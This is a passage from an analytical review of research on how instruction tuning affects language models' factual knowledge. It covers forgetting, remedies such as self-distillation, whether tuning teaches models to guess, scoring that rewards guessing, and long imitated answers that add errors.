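The model gives the answer with the highest score. Now suppose that training adds a new subject n with answer a. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the correct answer is p(a) − 1, as in the first section, and for any other answer it is p(y), where p is the probability that the model currently gives. One step of training with learning rate η therefore changes the matrix by

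ΔW = η (u(a) − ū) k(n)ᵀ, where ū = Σ p(y) u(y).

Multiplying this change by the key of an old subject o gives the effect on the old fact:

Δs(y, o) = η u(y)·(u(a) − ū) × k(n)·k(o).

The first factor depends on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. If the keys are at right angles, the old fact does not change, no matter how strongly training changes the new one.

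Suppose, for example, that Italy and Greece are the only answers and that their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. For Milan, Italy's score is 0.9 higher than Greece's. Bergadena is new to the model, which gives Italy a probability of 0.8, but the training data puts it in Greece. With η at 0.5, the answer factor is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Greece and −0.4 for Italy. If Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.28 and Italy's falls by 0.28, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.56, to 0.34. The model is now less wrong about Bergadena, so the answer factor for the next update is smaller, about 0.32.

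| New subject | Overlap with Milan | Italy's lead at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

With the second update, the model learns the new fact, Bergadena, and loses Milan.

Real training takes far smaller steps, and thousands of new places push Milan towards different countries, so much of the effect cancels. What remains is a fluctuation whose size grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new subjects. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

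P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ),

where m is the correct answer's lead before tuning, d is the length of the keys, and g is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with old ones and the learning rate. Facts with a small lead should go first, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues intend the formula to predict only which condition causes more forgetting, but with their own similarity figures it gets one comparison wrong. A million identifiers at a similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand recombined names give at most 10,000, even with perfect overlap. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, yet they cause a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. So the similarity in the table cannot be the overlap that matters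 for forgetting.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, and it suggests a way to limit the damage. They write each key as √α μ + √(1 − α) e, where μ is a part that all keys share, e is the subject's own part, and α sets how much the keys share. If the new answers cover the whole range of possible answers, the changes made through the shared part largely cancel, and only the subjects' own parts do lasting damage. Perhaps most of the identifiers' similarity to real cities lies in the shared part, since both are used as places.

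Dang and colleagues propose that the damage comes instead from a shift in attention. After training on unknown people, their models paid less attention to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording, and adding a small amount of known data near the end of training restored much of the attention and the accuracy. But in a comparable experiment, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, saw recall of old facts collapse while attention patterns stayed very stable. Kaplan and colleagues also found the full loss when they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and left the attention weights alone. Attention patterns can still shift in that case because the inputs to the attention layers change, but weaker attention seems unlikely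 to be the main cause everywhere.

### Two ways to limit the damage

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) finds that 90% of the parameter updates from tuning did not improve the models' knowledge, which suggests developers could restrict the updates without losing much. Kaplan and colleagues tried two restrictions, one for developers who do not need the model to learn new facts and one for those who do.

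The first is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the other weights. The loss function is unchanged. The model still learned the format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts, but it learned almost none of the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones. This worked only for the smallest model. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the attention matrices.

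The second remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts but penalizes other changes in its predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. Unlike the teachers of the previous section, this one writes no responses. It only supplies probabilities. They then trained on all 16,000 facts with the loss

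L = L_task + λ τ² · mean over tokens of KL(P_teacher ‖ P_model).

L_task is the usual loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Both distributions come from scores divided by a temperature τ. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

The teacher does not know the new facts either, so one might expect the penalty to stop the model from learning them. A simplified case shows why it need not. Take an answer of one token, set τ to 1, and let q(y) be the teacher's probability for token y. The loss is then smallest when the model gives the new answer a probability of

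(1 + λ q(a)) ÷ (1 + λ)

and every other token λ q(y) ÷ (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the new answer gets at least half, so it wins, while the other tokens keep their relative order. With λ = 1.5, it is sure of only 0.4, and a wrong answer that the teacher strongly favours can stay ahead. In their tests, a λ of 1.5 did slow the learning of new facts considerably.

| Training method (Qwen 2.5-1.5B) | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
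|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Penalties on how far the weights moved did no better than LoRA. They penalize all changes of the same size equally, whether or not those changes affect the answers for similar subjects. The penalty on predictions acts on the answers directly. Applying it to only the 76 tokens that the teacher found most probable worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The tokens that matter seem to be the plausible rival answers, such as the names of other countries.

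Kaplan and colleagues then tested both remedies on ordinary instruction data by tuning the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. A language model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned those facts into questions. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard tuning, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the tuned model's responses to the reference responses 50.5% of the time with standard tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training, compared with 38.8% for the base model.

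These results point in the same direction as the controlled experiment, but the evidence is weaker than the drops suggest. All three drops are measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any run, which standard tuning reached after its third pass through the data. The other two methods never got that high, and both finished at their own highest accuracy. Compared with the base model, standard tuning lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. Stopping after the third pass would have kept accuracy as high as either remedy did, much as Gekhman and colleagues would have predicted. But it is hard to know when to stop, because judged by preference scores, the best stopping point was after the fourth pass, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%.

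### Erased or only harder to recall

A model that answers a question wrongly after tuning may still have the fact in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text that leads up to the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if the model could complete the text or answer a question placed straight after it. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to answer four questions without that text, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject.

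The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. When models built to write out intermediate thoughts before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. No question required several steps of reasoning, so the thinking probably helped the models find what they had stored. Calderon and colleagues did not compare models before and after tuning, so their results make it plausible, but do not show, that forgotten facts are still in the weights.

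Some apparent forgetting is just a change in how the model answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions with explanations. Its score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. A quiz answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. Among 300 apparently forgotten questions, 77.3% of the failures occurred because the answer's format or length didn't match, and a prompt with four solved examples recovered 90%. A change in answer format cannot explain the 15 points in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, because the models trained with and without unknown facts had learned the same format.

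In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of facts that a model had stopped using. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, each by repeating the same statement. Afterwards it answered only 1% of the questions about the earlier facts correctly. But for facts on which it failed every question, the statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had originally gained. Many of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, as if the newer fact were interfering. O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since a model may assign a sentence a high probability without being able to use what it states.

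In the most direct test, Palit and colleagues trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with a different set of possible answers for each group. They then tuned it on new people whose answers came from B's set. Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the model had learned much, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The tuning data contained no facts about A, so the facts that the model recovered must have still been stored in it when recall collapsed.

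In their explanation, all the new answers lie in one region, so the updates made through the shared part of the keys add up instead of cancelling. This shifts every old fact in the same direction, and the new answers score higher than the old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. Subtracting the average shift from the scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

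In the same test on OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes. It never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues then removed the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix. This restored recall of most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So a model can still store most of the facts it fails to recall, even when recall declines steadily and does not recover.

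This is less clearly true of the facts that Kaplan and colleagues' models lost. Their new and held-out facts had the same countries as answers. In Palit and colleagues' small model, such an overlap slowly eroded individual facts, and removing the shared shift barely repaired them. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of held-out subjects changed position relative to one another instead of only moving together. Both observations suggest that a good part of the 15-point loss was real damage to individual facts, though Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether the interference erases facts or only blocks their recall.

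## Whether tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to guess

The experiments on forgetting don't show whether a model trained to state the Eiffel Tower's rivet count also starts making up rivet counts for other towers. The idea that tuning teaches a model to guess comes from a separate argument, which was originally about imitation in general.

### The behaviour-cloning argument

Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate an expert's actions. Instruction tuning is one example, with the writer of the responses as the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a forum post that dates from December 2021 at the latest, considers an expert who knows something, h, that the model does not. The best the model can do is to average over the values that h might have:

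P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the expert's response and P(h) is the probability the model gives to each value of h. Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing h and then writing as confidently as an expert who had observed it. If h is someone's birthday, the model guesses a date and states it as confidently as a biographer who knew it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, reproduced in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. Suppose the tuning data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already contains that fact, it learns to output facts it contains.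 If the data also includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never come across "Solo", it learns to guess. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's outputs, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate more for this reason.

Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Training a model on a fact it doesn't know may only make it memorize that one answer, which Goldberg considers harmless, though the results on forgetting suggest otherwise. The model may instead generalize from the example and learn to make things up.

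The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards the model for reproducing the target, whether or not the model knows what the target states.
2. The model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer.
3. Targets that state unknown facts train the model to answer even when this signal is low.
4. The model carries the habit over to questions outside the training data.

The first premise follows from the loss function, which has no term for what the model knows, but the others need evidence. The second matters because without the signal it assumes, no choice of targets could teach a model to abstain only on the questions it cannot answer.

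One reader of Goldberg's post objected that Schulman's account applies only when tuning leaves the stored facts unchanged. If tuning updates all the weights, the model can learn that the film is called "Solo", just as it would have in pretraining. But when asked about another film it doesn't know, the model still lacks the fact, and it has been trained only to answer. Gekhman and colleagues also found that models learn unknown facts slowly, so a short tuning run may end before the model has learned most of them.

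### The lowest loss on an unknown birthday

Suppose the tuning data asks for many people's birthdays and every target gives a date. If the model knows nothing about a person, and we ignore leap years, it can do no better on average than to give each date a probability of 1/365. Its loss on the date is then

−ln(1/365) = ln 365 ≈ 5.9 nats,

where a nat is the unit of the loss when the logarithm is natural. This is a high loss, but it is the lowest available. A model that has reached it still names a date whenever someone asks, and the date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

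Now suppose that the base model would have answered "I don't know" with probability q and spread the rest evenly over the dates. Its loss is 5.9 − ln(1 − q), which is 8.2 nats when q is 0.9. Training can therefore reduce the loss by 2.3 nats per question by removing the "I don't know" answer, without teaching the model anybody's birthday. This change lowers the loss for every unfamiliar person at once, unlike memorizing a date, which lowers it for only one.

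Whether tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to guess depends on the target answers. If half of the targets for questions about unfamiliar people were "I don't know", the model would minimize its loss by giving that reply a probability of one half. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) found that models consistently struggle to admit gaps in their knowledge. They suspect this is because instruction datasets emphasize answering over recognizing what the model doesn't know.

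It is easy to find language models that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Because DeepSeek-V3 had been through several stages of training, we cannot tell from this example which stage caused the guessing.

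### Whether a model registers what it does not know

Some of the evidence for an internal signal comes from the probabilities that models give to their answers. OpenAI's data, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Answers to which it gave a probability of 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

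Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The probes were trained to distinguish questions about real terms from questions about invented ones. They did this significantly better on tuned models, particularly in the later layers.

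A probe can succeed without detecting a lack of knowledge, though, because invented terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" may have a recognizable style. The researchers also found that the direction separating real from invented terms was nearly perpendicular to the one separating easy from hard questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02 or less. They consider this a good sign, because a model could then admit ignorance more often without losing knowledge. But a general signal of not knowing ought to respond to hard questions too, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about as close to perpendicular. The probes are therefore better evidence of a signal for unfamiliar names than of one for all missing knowledge.

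Stronger evidence comes from how models behave after they are trained to abstain. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, asked LLaMA 7B questions from TriviaQA. They then tuned it on the same questions, using the correct answer as the target where the model had been right and "I don't know" where it had not. After one pass through the data, the model answered 7,880 of 17,524 new questions and got 91% of those right. If it had refused at random, it would have needed to know about nine tenths of all the answers to score this well, which is far beyond a model of its size. So at least for short trivia questions, the model had a usable signal of whether it knew the answer.

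### Whether the habit reaches new questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the carry-over most directly. They propose that a model deals with unfamiliar training examples by learning one "blind guess" for all of them, the distribution

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for each, and P has to be the same for every question. In supervised tuning, the solution is the overall mix of targets among the unfamiliar examples. For birthdays, that is the even spread over 365 dates. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on the same distribution when it met an unfamiliar question in use.

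The experiments mostly used Llama 2 7B, and the results were checked on Mistral 7B. One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave its correct answer a low probability. One model was tuned on targets spread evenly over the four letters. Another was tuned on the same even spread for familiar questions, but on half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model tuned only on evenly spread targets approached an even spread. The other model's predictions approached half B and half C, so even its wrong answers followed the targets of its unfamiliar examples.

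The second test used TriviaQA. Here the measure of unfamiliarity was how many of twelve sampled answers the base model got wrong. Kang and colleagues tuned three models:

| Targets in the tuning data | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only | More and more "I don't know" |
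| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture that did not vary with familiarity |

The last two models were trained on equally many refusals, so the difference between them must come from which questions were paired with refusals. Including refusals in the data is evidently not enough to teach a model to refuse specifically when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The first model's behaviour fits the behaviour-cloning argument, because its training targets were all true and it still answered questions outside its knowledge.

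These tests cover short answers, and the new questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so training on a rivet count in a response about architecture might not make a model guess about medicine. However, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* that tuning on responses with rarely covered knowledge makes models more informative but less accurate on unseen tasks. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also cite a 2025 experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which standard tuning weakened models' ability to say "I don't know".

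Wee and Baghdadi tested Schulman's prediction about small models that learn from larger ones, which they call the knowledge mismatch hypothesis. They made a second set of targets in the same way as the first, but based on what the larger LLaMA 13B could answer. Some of these targets would state facts that the 7B model did not know. They then tuned the 7B model on each set for one to five passes. It gave an average of 1,491 wrong answers on the test questions after tuning on the second set, compared with 704 after tuning on the first. Wee and Baghdadi report a 125% increase, which is the average of the percentage increases for the five lengths of training. Correct answers rose by 11%.

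They conclude that this confirms the hypothesis, but the 13B model had answered more questions correctly, so its set of targets also contained fewer refusals. The 7B model may simply have learned to refuse less often. A better control would hold the number of refusals constant and change only which questions had them, as Kang and colleagues did. Each run produced about 1,570 more answers, with correct and wrong answers each rising by about 787. Blind guesses on open trivia questions would almost never be right, so the extra answers had some basis. The model seems to have started answering at a lower level of confidence, which is a milder effect than making up answers whenever it lacks the relevant knowledge.

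### Training on terms that do not exist

If tuning can teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, tuning on the right examples might teach it to admit when it doesn't know. HypoTermInstruct is a dataset of 11,151 questions built for this purpose. Many combine a real term with an invented one, and the target response explains the real term and says that the other doesn't exist. The developers checked that the invented terms were unfamiliar by looking for them with three search engines and in Dolma, a large body of pretraining text. Larger models wrote the responses.

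Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, in *HypoTermInstruct*, first reported 400 tuning runs on chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They tuned each model twice with each of 100 random training configurations, once on ordinary instruction data and once with some of that data replaced by the new examples. With the new examples, the score on questions about invented terms rose by a median of 1.36 points for one model and 26.46 for the other. The 2026 paper extended the experiment to base models, for 800 runs. Both datasets in each pair had 68,856 training examples, and the new examples made up about 13% of the dataset that included them. The table gives the median changes in points.

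| Starting model | Invented terms | Biographies (FActScore) | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The test questions came from two topics that were absent from the training data and shared no terms with it, so Gemma had learned more than a list of fake terms. Llama hardly changed. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the new behaviour used up too much of the limited capacity of Llama's LoRA matrices, but this is hard to check because they tested only two model families.

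The biographies matter most for the carry-over because they concern real people, and the gain on them was less than one point for every model. Their length changed by about 3% or less, so the gain did not come from writing much less. In one example, both models wrongly wrote that the singer Liam Payne was an actor. The control model then made up an acting career for him, while the other model stopped. This example comes from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, so it is probably not typical.

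We would expect a small gain on real people if the models had mainly learned to spot invented terms. The targets also teach the models to say "This does not exist", which is slightly different from admitting ignorance. That response is correct for a made-up technology but false for a real one that the model has never come across. The risk seems modest in practice, since outright refusals on questions about real terms rose by less than two points. The experiment shows only that the right targets can make models more cautious, at least in Gemma. It doesn't show that the ordinary data had taught them to guess, because the researchers did not compare the control models' guessing before and after tuning.

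### Why the forgetting experiments do not settle this

When Kaplan and colleagues used random identifiers as place names, the model had to name a country for every unknown place, yet it forgot very little. At first sight, this seems to conflict with the idea that the model learned a habit of guessing.

The result counts against a general habit of guessing as a cause of forgetting, since training on name-like names required an answer just as often and did far more damage. But a habit of guessing should not make a model get a familiar place like Milan wrong. In Schulman's picture, the model makes something up only if it doesn't have the fact. A model that guessed about every unfamiliar place and one that abstained could therefore have received the same score on facts the base model already knew.

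An experiment to measure guessing would ask the tuned model about identifiers that were not in the training data and count how often it named a country. It would also need a version of the training data with some abstentions. Otherwise every model, including the one trained on known facts alone, would have learned only to name countries.

The last point is also a problem for the behaviour-cloning argument. Targets that state only known facts include no examples of abstaining either. The loss on those targets doesn't determine what the model will do when it lacks a fact, so the tuned model may keep doing what the base model did.

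### Scoring that rewards guessing

Base models already guess, and Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect this. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contains no errors. The result applies to roughly calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. A model could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others, but it would then no longer match the distribution of its training text. On this account, instruction tuning can produce a model that guesses just by leaving the existing habit in place.

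Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives later training because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is always at least as good. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would score about 2.7 points on average, and one that abstains would score none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale and may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

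They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (which the paper misprints as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. Wee and Baghdadi's results, averaged over the five lengths of training, show how much the choice matters:

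| Source of the 7B model's targets | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 | 7,043 | 6,339 | 4,931 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 | 7,830 | 6,339 | 3,356 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that gives twice as many of them scores higher. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the two models tie, and with a penalty of three points, the model that guesses less scores much higher. A developer who chose between them by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that guesses more.

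Reinforcement learning trains the model directly on the scoring rule. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. A random guess among MMLU's four options scores an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the model increasingly abstained instead. This second rule has the same form as the one Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 0.6.

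Goldberg argued that truthful answers require reinforcement learning because supervised targets cannot take account of what the model knows. This claim is too strong, at least for short answers, because Kang and colleagues used supervised training to produce a model with well-placed refusals. Reinforcement learning also has a similar problem when the rewards come from another model. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a response was correct. If all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct responses, the reward model increasingly predicted "correct" for unfamiliar responses, including false ones. A reward model can therefore guess too, and reward guesses by the model it is used to train.

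*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and adds that reward models may favour long and confident answers over accurate ones. According to The Decoder, Schulman had already pointed out a related weakness in OpenAI's reward model. It learned which of two answers people preferred but gave no useful signal of how much better one was, so it could not teach a model exactly when to express uncertainty.

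A benchmark's scoring can affect a model only if developers train on similar rewards or use the scores to decide what to release. Scoring cannot explain the differences between Kang and colleagues' supervised models, because those differences came only from the training targets. It also does not force developers to release models that guess, since GPT-5 mini refused to answer many questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

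## How imitating long and detailed answers adds errors

A tuned model can answer a question correctly and then add details that are wrong. When a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, the model may give 1889 and then add a height and a rivet count, because the answers in its training data usually ran to several sentences. It imitates the length, structure and level of detail of those answers, even where it lacks the facts.

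When a model imitates the form of long, detailed answers, it makes errors in claims that nobody asked for, so it could avoid them by stopping earlier. A shorter answer would not help if the model had learned a false fact, such as the outdated height, because it would still repeat it. It also would not help if the model didn't know somebody's birthday, because it could only guess or abstain.

A model should also learn the form of answers easily, because nearly every example in a dataset of long answers trains it to write at length, while a specific fact, such as a rivet count, may appear only once.

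### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA base models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had shared online. They then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. A second ChatGPT answer to each prompt gives a rough upper limit on how closely the models could match, since ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time.

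| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training to imitate ChatGPT, the models scored lower on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. The 7B model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowdworkers nevertheless rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. In one answer comparing two machine-learning algorithms, that model used the same structure as ChatGPT, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was wrong throughout.

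The fall in the quiz scores probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions, like TriviaQA, penalizes correct answers in the wrong format, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with this kind of test. When they trained the same base models on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT, the scores rose to 22 and 27. Some of that gain may also be due to format. Still, training on conversations brought LLaMA's style close to ChatGPT's with no sign of a similar gain in knowledge.

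### Which words tuning changes

The main early study of what such answers contain is *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, by Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024). They tuned five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and the small Phi-1.5. Their data included two model-written sets, Alpaca and a similar medical set called MedInstruct; two human-written sets, Dolly and LIMA; and Tulu V2, a mixture of 326,000 examples. They tuned the models both with LoRA and by updating all the weights.

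To find out what tuning had changed, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the tuned model's response up to each token. They called the tuned model's next token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if the base model ranked it second or third, and shifted if the base model ranked it lower. For example, if both models would continue "The tower opened in" with "1889", that token is unshifted. If the tuned model then starts another sentence with "Additionally", which the base model ranked tenth, that token is shifted.

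With LoRA, the shifts were small and mostly near the start of each sentence, in words such as "However" and "typically". More training data hardly changed this. Full tuning shifted all kinds of words throughout the sentence. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA teaches a model how to begin a response, and that the rest comes from knowledge learned in pretraining.

But an unshifted token doesn't necessarily reflect something the model knows. Once a tuned model has written "Additionally, the tower contains", the base model has a first choice for the next token even if it doesn't know what the tower contains, and that choice may be an invented number. A change in a few opening words could therefore lead to a false claim made up almost entirely of unshifted tokens.

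GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers to 800 varied prompts on several qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the factuality scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Tuning data | Examples | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 2.94 | 2.32 |
| Dolly | 15,000 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| Tulu V2, sample | 1,000 | 3.48 | 2.13 |
| Tulu V2, all | 326,000 | 3.72 | 3.35 |

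LoRA tuning with 1,000 Tulu examples scored higher than full tuning with all 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues report that it also scored higher on medical questions than a model fully tuned on medical data, but their detailed scores for Llama 2 7B are nearly equal, at 4.35 and 4.37.

The comparison may be unfair to full tuning, because both methods used the same learning rate. Mistral 7B scored 4.29 after LoRA on Alpaca and 1.20 after full tuning, close to the lowest possible score. Full tuning evidently damaged much more than that model's factuality, and milder damage could explain part of the gap for Llama. Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for LoRA.

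The choice of examples also affected the score. Llama 2 7B scored 2.34 after full tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples, and 3.10 after tuning on about 9,000 that ChatGPT had selected for quality.

### The same data with shorter answers

LIMA's targets are long and come largely from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten them, keeping only what was helpful and factual, and called the result LIMA-Simple. The table gives average lengths for the targets and for the responses of fully tuned Llama 2 7B models. The lengths are supposedly in tokens, but judging by the printed responses, they are more likely in characters.

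| Tuning data | Targets | Model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |
| Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| LIMA-Simple | 523 | 542 |
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |

Models trained on longer targets wrote longer responses, and in some examples the extra length made the answer worse. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the LIMA-Simple model named the Chihuahua, while the LIMA model listed several breeds as small, including the Labrador retriever, which is not small. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the LIMA model called it a synthetic fibre related to nylon, then repeatedly listed uses for it, including concrete and asphalt, until the output was cut off.

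The scores give weaker support. With the shorter targets, helpfulness rose from 2.89 to 3.70 and factuality from 2.94 to 3.16, while depth fell from 2.17 to 2.08. But these scores are for LoRA, and the examples and the argument concern full tuning. Ghosh and colleagues list no score for full tuning on LIMA-Simple.

Four raters with doctorates also compared the two fully tuned models' responses, and Ghosh and colleagues report far fewer hallucinations from the model tuned on shorter answers. But even careful raters can miss errors in a long answer. For example, one response published as an example of accuracy calls a 1996 film Superman's second cartoon adaptation, although he had appeared in television cartoons since the 1960s.

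It is also unclear whether length caused the difference. A shortened target gives the model a shorter answer to imitate, but it also contains fewer facts that the model doesn't know. Either change could reduce errors. Separating the two effects would require comparing a model trained on long targets with one trained on short targets, where both sets contain only facts the model already knows.

### Words borrowed from similar examples

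Some of the wrong words seem to come from the tuning data. After full tuning on Dolly, Llama 2 7B answered that the smallest dog breed is the Cheshire Cat and that Jim Henson created Superman. Dolly contains a list of famous cartoon cats and a question about who created Sesame Street, whose answer includes Henson. With LoRA, the model got both questions right. The wrong answers are short, so a model can borrow words from its tuning data even when it isn't filling out a long response.

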